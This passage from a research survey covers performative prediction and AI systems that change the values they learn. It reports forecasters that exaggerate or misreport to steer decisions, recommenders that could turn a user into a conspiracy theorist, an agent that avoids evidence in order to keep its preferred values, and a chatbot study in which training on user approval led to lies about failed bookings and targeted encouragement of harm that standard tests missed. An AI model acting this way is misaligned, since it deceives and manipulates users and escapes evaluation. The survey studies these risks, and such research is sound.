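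The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping the prediction secret would not always help. He considered a person who knows everything the predictor knows, has time to work out what follows from it, and values surprising the predictor more than any difference between the options. Ana seems to value the vegetable dish 0.41 more, so for her the surprise would have to be worth more than 0.41. If the predictor's information then implied that she would take one dish, she could work this out and take the other. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about her choice.

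Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument assumes, without saying so, that both people can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what Ana will do, including what she will calculate, while Ana has to repeat all of the predictor's calculations. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. If the predictor finishes and Ana doesn't, she never learns the prediction, and it may well be right. If Ana has enough time and the predictor doesn't, the predictor has to guess. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both could finish, and they take Scriven's strange conclusion as evidence that both could not.

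This reply does not affect the simpler case in which someone tells Ana the prediction, so she has nothing to calculate. The predictor cannot get the prediction right by reversing it at the last moment, since Ana defies whichever prediction she finally hears. This does not require free will, because an engineer could easily build a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red.

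A forecaster can avoid the trap by predicting a probability. Scriven thought a defiant person could defeat these predictions too. If the forecast is that she will choose from a certain half of the options r per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule makes the forecast come true when r is 50. To defeat every percentage, Ana would need a rule with a jump in it, such as always taking vegetables when the forecast for vegetables is 50 per cent or less and never when it is higher.

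Nobody is likely to respond so sharply to the difference between 50 and 50.1 per cent. The noisy-rationality formula gives a smooth response instead. Suppose that Ana's value for the vegetable dish, relative to meat, is 0.41 plus a term for defiance:

0.41 + 2 × (1 − 2ŷ).

With β = 1, she takes vegetables on 17 per cent of days if the board shows a 100 per cent chance that she will, and on 92 per cent if it shows a zero per cent chance. If it shows 55 per cent, she takes them on about 55 per cent of days, so the forecast is correct, but it gives a cook little help in predicting what she will eat today.

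An organisation's response to a prediction can make the outcome jump even if nobody is defying the prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Any forecast above 70 per cent therefore leads to a risk of 20 per cent, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 90 per cent, so no single forecast is right. If a model is repeatedly retrained on the latest results, its forecasts will swing back and forth across the threshold.

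### Stable and optimal models

A machine-learning model usually makes a separate prediction for each person, and people's reactions change the data for the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their theory, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data from D.

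Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can be best:

- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data would return the same model. In symbols, θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) when θ = θ_stable.
- An optimal model has the lowest error after people have reacted to it, compared with every other model after people have reacted to that one. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

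Their example is a biased coin, which also works as a canteen app. Half the customers lean towards vegetables (x = 1) and half lean towards meat (x = −1). The app shows each customer her chance of taking vegetables, which it calculates as ½ + θx. Customers go along with the forecast to some extent, so the real chance is

½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ is how far customers lean one way without the app, and ε is the strength of the feedback. If both are 0.2, a customer who leans towards vegetables takes them 70 per cent of the time without the app. A designer who ignores feedback therefore sets θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70 per cent, but showing that forecast raises the actual figure to 74 per cent.

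If the designer retrains the app on the new data, θ becomes 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. That is the stable model, and the general formula is μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, the designer has to calculate the average squared error while allowing for the reaction:

0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a customer who leans towards vegetables | How often she takes them | Average squared error |
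|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by almost 7 percentage points, yet its average error is lower than that of the stable model, whose forecasts are exactly right. This is possible because squared error has two parts. If the forecast is p and the real chance is q, the average error is

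q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the customer is, and it shrinks as q moves away from 50 per cent. The optimal model makes customers more predictable by exaggerating, and this gain outweighs the loss of accuracy in the second part.

The choice of model also affects what a value learner infers. With β = 1, the noisy-rationality formula converts the 70 per cent without the app into a difference in value of 0.85. The formula gives 1.10 under the stable model and 1.19 under the optimal one, although the customer's leaning without the app is the same in all three cases.

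### When retraining settles down

Most companies deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The letters γ and β have different meanings here than in earlier sections. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, summed over all the moves. γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one for fixed data. β limits how much the slope of the error changes when the data change.

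The proof compares two starting models. After one round of retraining, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times what it was. If that factor is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so retraining approaches the same point from every start. In the app, the factor is 0.2, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. If any of the conditions on γ, β or ε fails, retraining may never settle.

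A stable model can still be a bad one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which it is the worst model available. The data consist of a single number, z = εθ, and the error is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β and γ both equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.7, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, so the model approaches θ = 0. Its error after people have reacted is

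(0.5 − 0.7)θ² = −0.2θ²,

which is highest at exactly θ = 0. In this example, the same thing happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The example is artificial, but it shows that reaching a stable model is no evidence of having found a good one. The designer sees only the data that the current model produces, and those data agree with it.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts. Let φ be the model in use now and θ its replacement. Then

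Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on today's data. Reducing it means learning what customers do. The bracket is the change in error from moving customers to a new pattern of behaviour, and reducing it means steering them.

Suppose the canteen replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On today's data, the new model has a higher error, 0.194 instead of 0.188. Once customers have reacted to it, its error falls by 0.011, to 0.183. The whole improvement comes from steering customers. A company that looked only at the final error would wrongly conclude that it understood its customers better.

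The app can end up steering customers unintentionally if its designer tries several models on real customers and keeps the one with the lowest error. Hudson lists such selection, including economic competition, among the ways steering could arise without anyone training a model to do it. Standard retraining, by contrast, treats the current data as fixed, so it rewards only learning from that data.

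### Measuring the effect of a forecast

The designer needs to know ε to calculate the stable or optimal model, but ordinary records may not reveal it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a model normally gives the same forecast to everyone with the same recorded features. If the app shows 70 per cent to every customer who leans towards vegetables, and 74 per cent of them take vegetables, nobody can tell from the records whether the app contributed 4 points or none.

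As with the consistent cook, randomising solves the problem. If the app shows similar customers either 60 or 80 per cent at random, and ε is 0.2, the two groups' choices will differ by 4 percentage points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that rounding can also help. If an app rounds to the nearest 10 per cent, customers just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but see different forecasts. Both methods require the company to record its predictions as well as what people did.

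The effect also occurs in practice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research on the property site Zillow, whose estimates of house prices influence what houses sell for, and on lenders, whose predictions of default determine interest rates and so a borrower's ability to repay. They also cite the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when a teacher or manager expects more of them. But these examples differ widely in how a prediction reaches people, so the canteen could learn little about its own customers from an ε measured in one of them.

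### Rewarding honest forecasts

Some alignment researchers have proposed building an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. A designer could train one with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes. But this is guaranteed only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, squared error can reward exaggeration, as in the canteen app example.

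Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied the size of this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it. They proved that, under mild conditions on how the world might respond, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

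They also derived limits on the inaccuracy. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, if L is the most that the real probability can move for each point of change in the forecast, then

|forecast − real probability| ≤ L × |forecast − ½|.

In the app, L is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 33 points from one half, so the limit on the error is 6.7 points, which is exactly the error in the table. In simulations with five possible outcomes, limits based only on the strength of the feedback were usually much higher than the actual errors, but the errors were still substantial. Over 948 random cases, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities, treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space.

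For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the error as close to zero as the designer likes, but the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities. The designer might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67 per cent and a few cents for accuracy near 50. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

An honest forecaster may still be able to choose which outcome to bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would each be correct once published. Under their quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, correct forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.82, while 60 per cent scores 0.52. The AI would therefore have no reason to prefer the 10 per cent forecast,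 under which the bank would probably survive, to the 90 per cent one.

Retraining removes the incentive to choose among fixed points by their score, because each round takes people's latest reaction as given. But the fixed point it approaches depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60 per cent move towards 10 per cent, and those that start above 60 move towards 90.

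### Forecasters who compete

Much of a forecast's influence comes through the decisions people make after hearing it. A decision-maker could therefore ask what would happen under each option before choosing, but this gives the forecaster a new reason to lie. Hudson discusses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with two options, the first with a 50 per cent chance of success and the second with a 25 per cent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens, and nobody can score its forecast for the option not taken.

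If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first option and the forecaster's expected score is ln(0.5), or −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because failure is then fairly predictable. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to misreport when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

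Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose that both forecasters claim 20 per cent for the first option and are honest about the second. Each gets zero. If one of them switches to the honest 50 per cent, the decision-maker takes the first option, and that forecaster gains

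−0.69 − (−0.92) = 0.22

at the other's expense (the figures are rounded). So the shared lie doesn't last. Steering the decision towards a predictable outcome no longer pays, since it would improve everyone's score equally and leave the differences unchanged. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the option she really prefers. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this competitive form can achieve it.

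He tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way, which rewarded them for influencing the decision, learned to steer it toward actions that were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all actions rose early, then fell sharply. Networks trained against a copy of themselves kept improving, as did the decision-maker's results. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

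The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used an artificial world. The method also protects only the choices the decision-maker lists. If a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes, a forecaster can still influence which dish she orders.

### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed another solution in 2017. A random device hides some of the oracle's answers, and the oracle receives a score only for those. Since nobody reads a hidden answer, it can't influence the outcome. If q is the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast, and S is a proper scoring rule, the expected score for a forecast p is

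P(hidden) × S(p, q).

The best report is q, and changing what readers do earns nothing.

At the canteen, the staff would leave the board blank on, say, one day in 20 and compare the forecast only with those days. The system would learn to forecast 60 per cent. If the staff posted that figure on the other days, only 50 per cent of customers would take vegetables, so the forecast would be accurate for the blank days but wrong for the days when people read it. Oesterheld and colleagues class such proposals as attempts to remove the influence of predictions, whereas they look for predictions that remain true after people react.

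In intensive care, doctors need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. A system scored on that would report a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care, and the doctors would then provide the care. Under ordinary scoring for accuracy, the system would do best by forecasting exactly 70 per cent, the closest it can get to 90 without triggering treatment, and that forecast leads to the most deaths. Scoring the first kind of forecast, however, requires the hospital to hide some of them from doctors, and those patients would go without extra care. A designer could make hidden forecasts rare, but the system would then have few cases to learn from.

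### Accurate forecasts that leave people worse off

When several forecasts would each come true if made, accuracy gives no reason to choose the one that is best for people. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining for accuracy can lead to the worst of them. In the paper's model, each member of a group decides whether to pay towards preventing a disaster. Everyone is safe if enough people pay, but otherwise everyone risks losing what they have. Each person wants to pay only if her own contribution would make the difference.

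Suppose five out of ten people must pay. A system publishes a forecast of who will pay, and everyone believes it. The system then retrains to predict that people will do whatever they did last time.

- If the first forecast names five people, each of them sees four others on the list and pays. The remaining five see that enough people are paying and don't. The forecast comes true and the group is safe.
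- If it names four people, each of those sees only three others and doesn't pay, while the other six see four and do. The next forecast names those six. Each now believes that the group can manage without her, so nobody pays.
- If it names any other number, nobody pays in the first round.

Once the system predicts that nobody will pay, nobody does, and its predictions are perfectly accurate from then on. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number of people from zero to ten, this happens ten times in eleven. Góis and colleagues prove that, for groups in which everyone affects everyone else, the chance of avoiding this outcome is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people.

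They also simulated networks of 20 people who trust forecasts less after seeing them fail. A system trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the group needed only 20 or 30 per cent of its members to contribute. A system trained to raise welfare did better for the group, but its forecasts were less accurate. In some networks this conflict is unavoidable, because no accurate forecast leads to success for everyone.

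These results assume that people act only on calculated self-interest. In the ultimatum game, proposers in most societies gave away more than self-interest would recommend, and people like that might contribute even when the forecast gave them a reason not to. The theorem also assumes that everyone fully believes the forecast. But it does show that a designer who aims only for accuracy still influences people, because the first forecast determines whether the group ends up safe or unsafe.

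### Models inside the world they describe

To account for its own influence, a forecaster has to include itself in its model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the difficulties of reasoning about a world that one is part of. The simplest is that the model cannot be large enough to be complete. A complete model of the canteen would include the computer running it, so one part of the model would have to contain a full copy of the whole.

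The true process is then missing from the possibilities the system considers, so its model is misspecified from the start. Demski and Garrabrant note that a learner that updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability can still predict almost as well as the best possibility it considers. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of causes and hidden quantities, such as a person's values, may be badly wrong.

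Self-reference would cause trouble even for a system with unlimited memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that hasn't been built yet. The builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no definite map can be right, just as no definite prediction of a defiant Ana can be. A related problem arises when two systems try to predict each other by running each other's programs. Neither finishes, because each is waiting for the other's result.

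Probabilities help here too. Agents can reason about each other without contradiction if they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. But this theory also assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power, so although it shows that consistent beliefs about such a world are possible, it doesn't give a designer a way to compute them.

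In practice, a forecaster can often use a very rough model of itself. The canteen app doesn't have to represent its own program, because a single number, ε, captures all of its influence on customers, and the staff can measure ε by varying the forecasts. This works only while ε and μ stay the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, which would stop being true if a year of forecasts changed customers' tastes.

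## When the learner changes the values it learns

A forecast affects Ana only if she hears about it, but a system that sets the menu affects her every day. When the canteen's system cooked more vegetables and put them at the front, she ate them more often and its estimate of her preference rose. Part of the rise may come from an increase in the counter's influence, c, which would be reversed if the dishes were moved back. But if those lunches have given her a taste for vegetables, her preference, v, has changed too, and the system is now satisfying a preference it helped create.

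A system that aims for satisfied customers can therefore succeed either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

### A reward function that can change

In the environments of earlier sections, actions could change the state but not the person's reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let actions change both. They use θ, which had a different meaning in the previous section, for everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's action helps determine both the next θ and the next state.

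In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. His two reward functions are:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the evaluations that Bob gives at each step, much as a recommender system counts clicks. The first conspiracy theory costs it 100, because Bob still hates such things, but each later one earns 100. Over H steps, the totals are

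always show them: −100 + 100(H − 1)

do nothing: 10H.

Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 to −100) and two steps (20 to 0), but converting Bob scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and ten steps (800 to 100).

Bob would currently rate three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of nothing at 30. After being converted, he would rate the conspiracy theories at 300 and the three steps of nothing at −300. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the designer has to decide which one to use.

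Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

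One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from people. Another reply is that if Bob really minded, he would rate the first conspiracy theory far below −100. He would have to rate it below −89,900 to protect himself over 1,000 steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his own figures, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' evaluations also assumes that they use the same scale, which nobody can check.

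### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. Some of them fail in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life, rating it −10 per step.

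| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even in a single step, since only the converted Bob judges |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Ignoring later changes should remove any reason to cause them | Can lock in early views, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
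| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives up improvements the system could bring, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | Rules out influence directly | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Still allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
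| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | One version may be the right judge | Somebody must choose, and the system may still change the person into someone else |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Nobody should be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time optimise something close to real-time reward. Training on comparisons is close to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, so flattering them or hiding information can make them prefer it. A system that learns a reward function once and then maximises it uses initial reward. Retraining it regularly may not help, because once Bob is converted, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

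### Why the length of planning does not solve it

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes a person's values develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Under real-time reward, a designer could remove this incentive in Bob's case by limiting the system to planning two steps ahead.

The same limit on planning would do harm in other cases. Clickbait gets more attention than ordinary news at first, but readers become disillusioned and value later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore keeps choosing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

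However, longer planning gives influence more time to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back after switching. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will change her, once it plans far enough ahead, if her long-run average evaluation would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it. Longer planning also allows influence that takes many steps, such as slow manipulation or teaching someone a difficult idea. A system that plans too few steps ahead to manipulate people may therefore be unable to teach them.

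### Learners that steer their own learning

A system may also influence the evidence it learns from. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies an agent that is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill people, and can ask. In a milder version set in the canteen, the system thinks it equally likely that Ana values only vegetable dishes or only meat dishes. It can cook one vegetable dish or three meat dishes, and it can ask her first. From what it has seen, it is sure she would say "vegetables".

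ask, then cook one vegetable dish: 1 × 1 = 1

don't ask, and cook three meat dishes: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The system expects to do better by not asking. If it could cook three vegetable dishes and only one meat dish, it would choose to ask, even if it had to give something up to get her answer.

The fault is that the system knows what Ana will say but hasn't changed its beliefs to match. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can change the probability the system expects to give to any reward function:

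expected probability after the action = probability now.

A system that is sure of the answer must then already believe it, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. A system can still learn from an answer it can't predict. If Ana is equally likely to give either answer, her reply will move the probability of "vegetables" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the average of those two outcomes is still 0.5.

This condition is still not quite enough. Suppose the system doesn't yet know which dish it can cook three of, and a reliable colleague is about to say that Ana values whichever dish is scarcer. Hearing this would cut the system's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it has an incentive not to listen, even though the probability of "vegetables" would stay at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as which dish is scarce. He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which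 gains nothing by blocking or encouraging a change in its values.

A system that prefers one answer has many ways to get it. Armstrong mentions leading questions, ambiguous wording, choosing whom to ask, and asking when people are tired. His condition removes the incentive to use these methods, at least for an ideal reasoner. It may not stop the system from changing Ana's values, though. That depends on whether the "right" reward function means her values today or her values later, and the eight objectives differ in which they choose.

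### Predictors that change patients' minds

An unconscious patient cannot say which treatment she wants. Most patients have left no written instructions, and relatives are unreliable guides. Some researchers therefore propose training a model to predict what she would choose. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, objects that training for accuracy rewards such a model as much for changing patients' preferences to fit its predictions as for predicting them correctly. People tend to like things more after being exposed to them, so a patient who reads that she probably prefers radiation to surgery may come to prefer it.

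Sharadin accepts that any prediction people use will have some influence, and that a doctor may try to talk a patient out of a harmful choice. But Sharadin thinks it is wrong to change a patient's preference in order to improve a model's score. Hospitals can remove doctors' incentive to do this by giving them no stake in the model's accuracy. Sharadin knows of no way to establish that a trained model lacks the same incentive, and thinks ethics boards should block trials with patients until researchers find one.

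The risk depends on who sees the predictions. A prediction made after a patient has lost consciousness can't change her mind. The risk arises when people who can still decide see the predictions and their later answers count towards the model's accuracy. Even then, as with the canteen app, ordinary retraining would not reward a model for influencing people's answers, but keeping the most accurate of several models might.

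The accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. Kim points out in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* that a system that predicts a person's social withdrawal will look wrong if it helps her meet people, and may look right if it narrows her activities.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training for users' approval produces harmful influence in real language models. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users whom other language models simulated, and the researchers trained it on the users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Within a few rounds it had learned to do the following:

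- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

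Remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of their trips. Williams and colleagues also tested planning up to ten steps ahead and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the theory that longer planning strengthens the incentive to influence users.

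All the users were simulated, and most of what the model learned would change a user's beliefs or ratings more than her values. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, but argue that a model might find the few real users who respond this way. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on feedback from real people led models to mislead those people about whether answers were correct.

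### Influence measured in people

Several experiments have measured how feeds and chatbots affect people. Kanwal and Tran cite two on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, changing what the feed showed changed the emotions people expressed. In the other, before the 2018 American elections, people who lost access to Facebook read less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a learning system on values. People can express a different emotion without valuing anything differently, and losing Facebook means losing friends' posts as well as the system that ranks them.

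Writing assistants can change their users' opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side of a policy question, and their own views moved towards that side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews research in which most participants did not notice such influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

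Conversations can have longer-lasting effects. Teng and colleagues found that when a chatbot was instructed to change people's moral judgements, a five-minute conversation changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, the reverse of what happened to Bob, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

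Rahman and colleagues tested models that, unlike those in the conversations above, had no side to argue. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay with a partner. Three-quarters of the participants first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other participants read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same models' answers.

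After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change was in how much they valued things like success and status. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 and was no longer significant. Participants did not come to share a ranking of values, and how much they liked the model did not predict how far they shifted.

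Extra time to think, rather than the models' replies, may have caused the shift, since the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading. Because the shift faded so quickly, it looks more like a temporary change in people's choices than a lasting change in their values. A learner that collected choices only just after a conversation could not tell which had happened.

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with the AI, people became more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from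 people, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title for chatbots that flatter their users.

Shi and colleagues' participants may have discovered that the AI listened better than they had expected. In that case, only their beliefs about how to satisfy their values would have changed, not the values themselves. The 28-day study makes it less likely that the effect is only a reaction to novelty, but a preference for a kind of listener can change because of a change in either values or beliefs.

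### Assistants that hold people back

A system can also affect values without gaining anything from it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns her values and also influences them. With one value, and leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, their rules are

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V).

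V is the person's value, M is the assistant's estimate of it, and E is the value that would serve her best under current social conditions. The assistant updates its estimate at speed λ and pulls her value towards that estimate with strength α. She also learns from experience at speed w.

Suppose social conditions shift steadily by an amount d at each step. V and M eventually move at the same speed, and the person stays behind by

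E − V = (d/w) × (1 + α/λ).

If d is 0.01 and w is 0.1, she is 0.1 behind without the assistant's influence. A slowly updating assistant, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, increases the gap to 0.5. If it updates ten times faster, the gap is 0.14. In the canteen, an assistant that planned Ana's lunches from old records could keep her eating meat long after her friends had stopped.

She might not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. If her values and the estimate are equally out of date, she keeps trusting the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and norms change.

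This is a prediction from assumed rules, and nobody has measured α over years of use. The short-lived shift that Rahman and colleagues found suggests that one conversation has little lasting effect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of thousands of conversations. The model also treats adapting to social conditions as an advantage, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes have a moral duty to resist those conditions. An assistant that updated quickly would, for example, come to share Bob's conspiracy theories.

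### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it affects her:

- It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- She must be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It must not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline.
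- It must not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit would not protect Bob, because the converted Bob is pleased with what happened. The fourth would, if someone can show that the conspiracy theories are false, and it would still let the trainer nudge Diana as long as the trainer told her the truth. Kanwal and Tran's model can separate the two cases because it represents beliefs and preferences separately. But a feed could make someone care more about status without telling her anything false. The third limit would then matter most, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a change in preferences and how much to allow.

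They also leave open what to compare it with. The obvious baseline, a world without the system, is hard to define because a feed has to show something and a canteen has to put some dish first. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor.

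The last of the eight objectives allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the baseline of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed it, acknowledge that it is very cautious, and Kanwal and Tran expect it to recommend doing nothing in most real situations. It can also rule out an action because of how a version of the person who may never exist would rate it. Suppose the system could show Bob a factual article. Bob would rate the article at 20 and doing nothing at 10, while the converted Bob would rate them at −150 and −100. The objective rules out the article because the converted Bob would rate it below doing nothing, even though reading it would never have converted him.

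A designer could instead weigh the different versions of Bob against each other. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the designer takes a weighted average of the two Bobs' ratings, converting him becomes the best policy once the converted Bob has more than about 35 per cent of the weight. The result depends on the weights, which Bob's reward functions do not specify.

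### When people want to change

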